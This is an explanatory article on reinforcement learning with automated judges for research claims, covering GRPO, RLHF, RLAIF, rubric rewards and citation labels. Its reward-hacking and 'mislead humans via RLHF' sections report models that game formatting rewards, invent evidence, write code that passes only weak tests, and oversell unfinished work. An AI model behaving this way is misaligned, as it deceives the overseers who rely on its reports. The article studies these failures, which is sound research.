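# Training language models with automated feedback on research claims and other judgments that are hard to verify

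## How the training works and why research claims are hard to check

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer, some procedure turns the answer into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. When a problem has a known solution, as in most school mathematics, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the policy's answer with an answer key. Claims about research often have no answer key, so developers use an automated judge, usually another language model, whose verdict serves as the reward. This approach developed from training on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), by way of training on ratings from AI systems (RLAIF) and on rewards that a program can verify (RLVR).

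### One claim, eight answers

Take the claim that method A outperforms method B on some benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Suppose researchers have run both methods and A scored higher, so the claim is true. The policy gets a description of the methods and the benchmark, but not the scores, and has to answer "true" or "false".

The policy answers this prompt eight times. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the eight chains of reasoning differ and may reach different verdicts. A program checks the last word of each answer and gives a reward of 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If two answers get a 1, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make those two more likely and the other six less likely, then moves on to the next claim.

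How hard to push each answer is a matter for the algorithm. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model. An older algorithm, PPO, needed a second model of about the policy's own size to estimate what reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO drops the second model and uses the average reward of the group. Each answer gets an advantage:

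advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With two correct answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Another term limits how far a single step can usefully move a token's probability, and a further term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

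| Correct answers out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A group of answers with identical rewards produces no update. If all eight answers get 0, or all eight get 1, every reward equals the mean, so every difference from the mean is 0. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that, for rewards of 1 and 0, the update from one prompt equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast. The contrast is the average direction in parameter space that favours the correct answers, minus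 the average direction that favours the wrong ones. In the example above, two correct answers at +1.73, averaged over eight, put a weight of about 0.43 on the first direction, which is the group's standard deviation. Six wrong answers at −0.58 put the same weight on the second. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous.

Unanimous groups are common. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the chance that all eight answers succeed or all eight fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about 66% when p is 0.05 and under 1% when p is 0.5. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. If the policy gives the same wrong verdict on a research claim all eight times, it gets no correction from that claim, even though such consistent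 errors are the ones most in need of correction.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, while another, DAPO, keeps it but discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. In every version, the algorithm receives only ones and zeros, whether or not they match the truth of the claims, so swapping the labels would train the policy to be wrong just as smoothly.

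Two features of the setup matter more for research claims than for mathematics. First, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of an answer, so training makes a careful argument less likely if its verdict is wrong and a bad argument more likely if its verdict is right. Second, a true-or-false question is easy to guess. A policy that guesses at random will get about half the answers in each group right, and the multiplier on the update is largest at an even split, even though the four "correct" answers contain no better reasoning than the other four. Over thousands of claims these accidents should mostly cancel, leaving the policy to learn whatever predicts the label, which may or may not be what makes claims true.

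### Who gives the verdict

In this example, the policy is trained as a research judge. It gives a verdict on a claim and is rewarded for matching a label fixed beforehand. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way to pick which of two research ideas had scored better on a benchmark. They sampled four answers per prompt and gave a reward of +3 for the right label and −3 for the wrong one, plus a small reward for correct formatting. (The GRPO formula would turn +3 and −3 into the same advantages as 1 and 0, since it removes the scale.) *ToolSciVer* (2026) likewise rewards a policy for the correct verdict on a scientific claim, with additional reward terms for format, length and sparing use of tools.

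In the other arrangement, the policy writes the research and a separate judge evaluates it. The policy's writing has no existing label because the text is new.

People often confuse the two, partly because one can be used to train the other. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built both in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. Their Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations, earning a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their Scientific Thinker reads one paper and proposes a follow-up idea. During training, it writes a group of ideas for the same paper, and the Judge compares every pair (28 comparisons in a group of eight). Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The rest of the GRPO calculation is the same.

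After this training, the larger Thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of cases. The figure was 73.0% when the judge used during training was an untrained model, so teaching the judge about citations helped, though most of the improvement came without it. Three other language models picked the winners and nobody carried out the ideas, so the result is good evidence that the Thinker learned to write what language models prefer, but much weaker evidence that the ideas would work.

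A policy that only outputs "true" or "false" cannot influence the label, but a policy that writes the text a judge reads can learn to write text that the judge wrongly accepts. High accuracy at labeling claims therefore does not qualify a model to judge text from a policy trained on its verdicts. Mule and colleagues suggest that their trained model could supply rewards to research agents, but they did not train any agent with it. Verdicts can also vary widely with the choice of judge. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation of papers written by an automated research system, in which the share rated comparable to the human originals ranged from 13.64% to 81.82% depending on the judging model.

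### Why the label is hard to get

The claim about A and B was easy to score only because somebody had already run both methods. Running both is expensive, and the results often don't settle whether the claim is true. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of comparison an objective task because one can always find the truth by implementing both ideas, which is right in principle.

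Checking a model's answers to a mathematics problem against a key costs almost nothing, but running the experiments it proposes is expensive. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 records of machine-learning experiments that had taken 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about 65 hours each. Small pretraining runs averaged 18 hours, and reinforcement learning on code averaged 407. If a model proposed eight experiments in answer to one prompt and a developer ran them all to obtain the rewards, they would take around 520 processor-hours and cost about $1,000 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume.

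Even if the developer pays, the evidence may still be too weak to support a 1 or a 0. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published claims of the form "A outperforms B". One popular benchmark, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks from reinforcement learning. Averaged over ten runs with different random seeds, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME'24, and the model they started from scored 28.7, with standard deviations of roughly 5 to 8 points. None of the differences was statistically significant. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0 and improved robustly across benchmarks, so the retest was able to confirm a claim.

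Those seeds changed only how a finished model sampled its answers. Training the same model again with another seed adds further variation, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found to be about twice as large in its own experiments. Few papers report this variation. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes published claims of superiority that rest on differences of 0.008, 0.0132 and 0.0173 and were not tested with other seeds. It concludes that such claims "are not valid". Anyone who builds training labels from published comparisons will therefore treat some chance results as ground truth.

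A solid result in one setting can also reverse in another, so a claim that a method helps can't be judged true or false unless it specifies the model. One of the experiments that Wang and colleagues collected tried a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. Most records of similar changes on other models showed gains, and a simple statistical predictor using those records forecast an improvement. But the variant made performance worse on a model whose standard recipe already used Muon.

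One way to check a research claim is to have an AI agent repeat the work. Salunkhe and colleagues chose one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and decided in advance what number would count as success. They gave AI agents a computing budget of up to 96 H100-hours per paper. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results where the original researchers had released code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% where the agent had to train the model again, and 15% where it had to write the code from the paper. The test did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which might well do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, and the most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A failed reproduction may therefore be due to the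 agent's mistakes rather than a false claim, and a reward of 0 would not distinguish between the two.

Reproduction rates also depend on what counts as a claim and as a success. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that an AI system reproduced 76.6% of 1,695 quantitative claims and 79.8% of 495 qualitative ones. The claims came from just 20 papers and were small, about 110 per paper, so these rates are hardly comparable with those from a test of one central result per paper.

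Competent analysts can disagree even when they have the data. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) tested published finance claims with many alternative analyses, and on average only about a quarter of the analyses supported a given claim. A separate test checked whether the main published estimate could be reproduced with the same sign, a similar size and a p-value below 0.10 (a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). Of 305 claims that predicted a direction, 128 passed. Another 16 passed when the p-value limit was raised to 0.20, so whether those claims score 1 or 0 depends on a conventional cutoff.

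Some evidence takes years to arrive. Citations are a popular proxy for a paper's importance, but as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, some papers attract few at first and become very influential later. Labels based on early citation counts will underrate these papers.

Finally, a claim can be well supported and still be false. Hochlehnert and colleagues found models that improved on AIME'24 but showed no significant gain on AIME'25, a newer set of the same kind of problems. They read this as overfitting, meaning that the training had fitted the models to the old test. Someone with only the AIME'24 results would have had decent grounds for saying that the training improved mathematical reasoning in general. A judge that checks whether the evidence supports the claim would be right, by that standard, to accept it. The developer wanted to reward true claims, but a judge can usually assess only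 whether a claim is supported by what is in the document, and the binary reward doesn't record the difference.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In November 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote about crisp and fuzzy tasks on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms and adds a third in an argument about handing AI safety research over to AI.

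A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though people may still judge it well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though almost nobody could write down the rule for doing so. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Most 19th-century physicists accepted it without good evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up.

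Averaging the judgments of more experts reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct systematic errors that the experts share. Polling more physicists in 1880 would have produced a more confident label in favour of the aether. A model rewarded for matching that label would have learned the mistake along with the physics, and no measure of its agreement with experts would have revealed the mistake.

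Fuzziness alone is less of an obstacle. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of writing, where people can provide a reliable training signal without being able to state the criteria, and models have become good at it. Research claims can fall at different points on the scale. "A scored higher than B in these logs" is crisp. "A is the better method" is fuzzy, for the reasons above, and "A is the direction the field should pursue" is probably hard to supervise. The wording of all three is similar, so a dataset of research claims can easily mix them under the same binary labels.

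There are signs that models are weaker, or at least less honest about their work, on tasks that are hard to check. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks overestimate ability because they include too few fuzzy tasks, which are hard to grade, and notes that models seem to do worse when people grade by hand. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* complains that AI systems oversell results and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger tasks and on ones that a program cannot easily check. Both are observations from practice rather than controlled experiments, but they fit what one would expect from the training loop.

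### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, without doing the task better. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, including answers rewarded by mistake.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers* that reinforcement learning optimises for what the checker rewards, whatever its designer intended. Mule and colleagues saw a small example when training a model to reason about two ideas before choosing between them. Part of the reward was for putting the proper markers around the reasoning. Partway through training, one version stopped reasoning but still received the formatting reward. After they added a penalty for answers under 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its verdict.

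This version still chose the right idea 72.7% of the time, slightly more often than the versions that Mule and colleagues had first trained on examples of reasoning, which reached 71.35%. That part of its reward therefore reflected correct choices. One of the other versions also drifted, but in a different way. It began to give justifications such as that an idea was "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Checking the label could reveal a wrong choice, but no part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasons.

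## How human-feedback training led to automated judges

Most early successes of reinforcement learning came from games and simulations, where a programmer could write the reward as a formula. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a task like scrambling an egg. Having a person rate every attempt was impractical, because the systems of the 2010s needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people for a small number of judgments and trained a second neural network to predict how people would judge the other attempts.

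Contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the clip that looked better. Each choice took three to five seconds. The second network, now called a reward model, learned to give higher scores to the behaviour in the chosen clips, and the policy trained on those scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's behaviour. Fifteen minutes to five hours of their time was enough for most tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

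The policy trained on a neural network's predictions of what people would prefer, so it could exploit errors in those predictions. Christiano and colleagues found that they could prevent this by continuing to collect human comparisons while the policy trained.

### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two clips is not yet a number. To get one, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

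probability that a person prefers A = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and training corrects the scores nearly three times as strongly.

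People also make mistakes, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction in this example to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so a score by itself doesn't show whether an answer is good. This is a serious limitation for research claims, because if a rater compares two false claims, one still wins and training will move the policy towards it.

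### Paying people to compare text

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) applied human-feedback training to summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers had often scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE is free to run, but it agreed with human raters only about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models. On summaries from the models trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

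Training on human feedback took 64,832 human comparisons of summaries and thousands of hours of paid work. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones in 61% of cases. For a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced the preference for the feedback-trained models by about 5 points.

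The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When raters improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training the policy too far to maximise the reward model's score eventually produced summaries that people judged to be worse, an effect called over-optimisation.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to almost any request a customer might type. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking used their time efficiently, since ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those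 from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Human-feedback training then became a standard part of building chatbots, including ChatGPT.

As the tasks broadened, it became harder for raters to check the answers. A rater can tell whether a summary of a Reddit post is faithful by reading the post, but InstructGPT's raters had to infer what a stranger wanted and judge answers on any subject. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data and asked raters to prioritize the other two only in the final evaluation. They acknowledged that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their raters and themselves.

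### Models in place of raters

Changing which responses a preference model scored highly meant collecting tens of thousands of new human choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced the human choices about harmful content with choices made by a language model applying 16 written principles.

Bai and colleagues first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained it on the rewritten versions. Then they generated pairs of answers to provocative prompts. They gave a language model each pair with one randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say, and it chose "A" or "B". This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. They mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

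Crowdworkers rated the result as less harmful than models trained on human labels, but the comparison was not quite fair to the human labels. Earlier raters had often favoured evasive answers, and for the new tests Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer an answer that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless. The models trained on the old labels had therefore learned to satisfy different instructions from the ones used to judge them. This also favours the new method, because a developer can quickly rewrite a principle and regenerate the labels.

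With no person reading the pairs, odd preferences could go unnoticed until the policy exaggerated them. Policies trained for too long began to lecture, or to add the same soothing phrases to most replies to provocative prompts. The labelling model could also be overconfident when it reasoned before choosing, giving nearly every choice a probability close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

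The earlier researchers had not compared human and AI labels on equal terms. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did so in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), training otherwise similar policies on each kind of label. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and preferred the one trained on human labels to that baseline 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and when the two policies were compared directly, people preferred them about equally often. In the harmlessness test, people rated 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, against 76% from the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

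The AI labels for summaries matched the human ones 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% agreement among people in the same data. The comparison somewhat favors the model, since Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. A much smaller labelling model matched the human labels only 62.7% of the time, yet the policy trained on its labels still beat the baseline in 68% of cases. Apparently a poor judge can be good enough if its errors mostly cancel out. There is less reason to expect this on the hard-to-supervise tasks of the previous section, where the errors are all in the same direction.

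Lee and colleagues also tried using a language model directly as the judge, without a reward model. During training, they had it rate each new answer from 1 to 10 and used the average rating, weighted by the probability it gave each number, as the reward. If it put 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the score would be 7.1 before rescaling. For summaries, the policy trained this way beat the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for one that used a reward model trained on labels from the same small model. One likely reason is that a reward model is trained on the policy's early answers and becomes outdated as the policy changes.

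### Single labels instead of pairs

The preference-learning methods in the projects above need people to compare at least two answers. Outside a labelling project, people rarely do this and instead press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on the one answer they got. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how to train on such labels.

KTO computes the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under a frozen reference copy. Training raises this ratio for answers marked good and lowers it for answers marked bad. An answer has less effect on training when its ratio is far above or below a reference point estimated from other answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues took this pattern from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people value gains and losses, and named the method after them. KTO uses no separate reward model. On models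 with 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat training on pairs of answers.

The labels are easy to collect because they leave out the reason. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that a "bad" mark in such data can reflect an unknown mix of faults. A thumbs-down on a research summary might mean that the claim was false, that the prose was dull, or that the reader didn't like the conclusion. A policy trained on these marks learns to avoid whatever readers dislike, even though each mark looks the same as the 0 that an answer key gives to a wrong answer.

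### Approval without correctness

The labels record approval, whether they come from people or from models imitating people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can raise approval without making answers more correct.

They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained it against two reward models in turn, one built from general chatbot preferences and one from human judgments of similar arguments. In the second, the model wrote a program and received a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

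Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students judged answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose in all three settings. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

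| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Human error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges kept up their effort, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests the judges wrote. One passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

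*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code for the reading experiment and found that the model rarely had enough information to answer correctly. During training, the code cut the passages off so early that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models never saw the passages, so they couldn't check the answers against them. Training could therefore reward the model only for arguing persuasively.

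Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't fully support this. When they removed the text again and kept the newer setup, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the change of model or prompting had already removed that pattern. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two settings, though they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

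The original team defends the setup as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They argue that truncation is common in training software and that a rater with little time also can't check a long source. The argument about raters is partly convincing, but the original paper had presented its pipeline as standard practice and hadn't mentioned either restriction.

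The human measurements are still valid. People who had the passage accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. These results are good evidence that a policy becomes misleading when its judge can't see the facts, but weak evidence that ordinary human-feedback training makes policies misleading by default. Judges of research often can't see the facts. The Scientific Judge of Tong and colleagues, for instance, reads only titles and abstracts.

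Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded actual correctness. Answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

### Programs in place of reward models

By then developers were moving to rewards of that kind wherever they could. *Tülu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its developers used these rewards for math problems and for instructions where a program can check whether the model complied, such as using a word a given number of times.

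*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a version trained with GRPO and rewards from fixed rules alone, without first being shown examples of worked reasoning. Its score on the AIME'24 problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The developers avoided a neural reward model because, in their experience, policies learned to exploit one over long runs, and retraining it would have taken more resources and made the process more complex.

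Checking answers with a program requires no human raters, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But most of what people ask for has no answer key. A program can also reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours". Its verdicts are only as reliable as its checks, as the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment illustrate. Programs never fully replaced reward models. DeepSeek-R1's developers went back to reward models for general requests in the last stage of training, and other developers also combined the two kinds of reward.

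### The return of model judges

In 2025 and 2026, developers again used language models, this time to make rewards as clear as right-or-wrong ones for tasks that no program can check. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how they extended the methods that had made preference labels cheap to produce rewards based on rubrics, or lists of criteria. Some of the new judges, such as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, write their own criteria before grading, while Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA got their criteria from people.

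Wang and colleagues began with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three written human comments per answer. A language model read each comment and turned it into yes-or-no principles. For example, a complaint that some code lacked explanatory notes became "includes inline comments: no". The model had to quote the words of the comment that supported each principle, and a program discarded principles whose quotation didn't match. The researchers also dropped principles marked "partially", about 14% of the total, and kept a principle only if every other person who had commented on the answer had raised something similar. Together, the filters reduced the initial 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and the last one accounted for most of the reduction. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle 88.9% of the time.

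The judge reads a prompt, an answer and one principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". The reward is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". With probabilities of 80% and 20%, the reward is 1.39. A reward of 0 means an even split, whereas a Bradley–Terry score of 0 has no fixed meaning. The judge also sees only one answer at a time, so it can't favour whichever comes first. Order can bias judges that compare answers. Wang and colleagues found that one such judge, RewardAnything, was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

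On JudgeBench, a test of whether a judge can pick the correct one of two answers, the new judge scored 76.3%, compared with 68.9% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data. The two models tied on the mathematics questions. Much of the new judge's overall advantage came from Wang and colleagues choosing a suitable principle for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the score fell to 70.9%. Someone who wants to judge research this way would have to know which principle matters for which claim.

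A second version, which reasons before it answers, scored 81.4% on JudgeBench but took more than a hundred times as long as the quick version. It scored lower than the quick version, 83.8% against 91.6%, on a test that also covered qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason give too much weight to correctness when asked to judge other qualities. This tendency might be useful for judging research claims.

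They then used the reasoning judge to train a policy, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when the Bradley–Terry model supplied the reward. Language models also grade that benchmark, so the gain shows that other models rated the answers higher. Showing that the answers were more accurate would require human experts or an answer key.

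The written comments give the reason for a rating, which a thumbs-down leaves out. But "accuracy of information: yes" still records what a few readers believed about an answer, and the agreement filter removes anything that only one of them noticed. If one of three reviewers points out that an experiment lacked a control group and the other two don't mention it, the judge will not learn from that comment.

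## Taking labels from citations, benchmark results and past experiments

Large training sets for research judges usually replace a question that has no recorded answer, such as whether a research idea is good, with one that does, such as which of two papers has more citations. A developer can look up citation counts for millions of papers. The developer chooses a recorded outcome, compares two papers or ideas, and labels the one with the better outcome as the winner. This label correctly answers the recorded question, but it is a proxy for the vaguer judgment, and the developer hopes the two usually agree.

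Comparing pairs of papers from the same field and period also removes some differences in citation counts that have nothing to do with quality. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and papers in large fields collect them faster, so a fixed cutoff, such as 50 citations, would largely sort papers by age and field.

### Citations

Tong and colleagues, whose Scientific Judge appeared in the first section, started from 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. Papers with 20 and 10 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 80 would not, because the lead is only 20% of 100. The dataset, SciJudgeBench, has 720,341 training pairs, about 83% of them from physics.

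The judge's input includes each paper's title, abstract and date. Training uses GRPO, with eight answers per pair and a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer.

The test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training set. The two papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half the more-cited paper's count. These gaps were wider than in the training pairs, which should make the test pairs easier. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 58.1% to 77.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. The larger trained model beat it by 11 pairs in 1,000, too few to say which model is better. The larger trained model was ahead in mathematics and physics but behind in computer science, where it scored 83.5% against 87.5%.

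Tong and colleagues asked about every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, because models that compare two texts often favour whichever comes first. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times, which makes these percentages harder to reach than if each pair were asked about once. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average (0.5 × 0.5), and one that always answers "A" scores 0% because it names a different paper each time. A model with no ability to judge research has to pick the same paper in both orders to reach 50%, for instance by always choosing the title that comes first in the alphabet.

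A score far below 25% is therefore a sign of order bias. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 5.3% to 61.9%. Much of that gain, and some of the larger models' gains, could come from learning to ignore the order.

A judge might also do well by remembering which papers became famous. Tong and colleagues checked this with 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs. The 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. They also looked separately at 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after the untrained model's release, and accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 69.6% to 81.4%. The model could not have learned about those papers beforehand, so memory does not explain the gain.

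The citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as something much longer-term:

impact of a paper = sum, over every future year, of the citations it can expect in that year

The label compares two citation counts on a single date, so the test shows that the judge can predict early citations, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can predict the long-run quantity in the definition.

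### What a citation label measures

A citation records that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, which is closer to a measure of attention than of truth. The judge's other results fit that reading. Without further training, the 30-billion-parameter judge predicted which of two papers had the higher Altmetric score 86.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the untrained model. Altmetric scores measure mentions in news, social media and policy documents. The judge also predicted which of two conference submissions had higher review scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%. This second test was easy because Tong and colleagues used only submissions near the top and bottom of the ratings, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

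Training still improved the judge's accuracy by at least 8 points on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, so the judge has learned more than which research groups are famous. Training helped less in distant fields. On 160 pairs of biology papers, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 65.0% to 70.6%.

In one published example of reasoning that earns the reward, the judge compared a paper proposing a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a paper on generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm paper, reasoning that optimization methods stay useful for longer while data pipelines change often. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't depend on whether the algorithm works. Citations also include criticism. Researchers have cited the retracted 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism more than a thousand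 times, often to refute it. Under the labelling rule, it would rank above nearly any sound paper from the same year.

### Rewarding ideas with the citation judge

Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train the Scientific Thinker, rewarding each idea with its win rate within its group.

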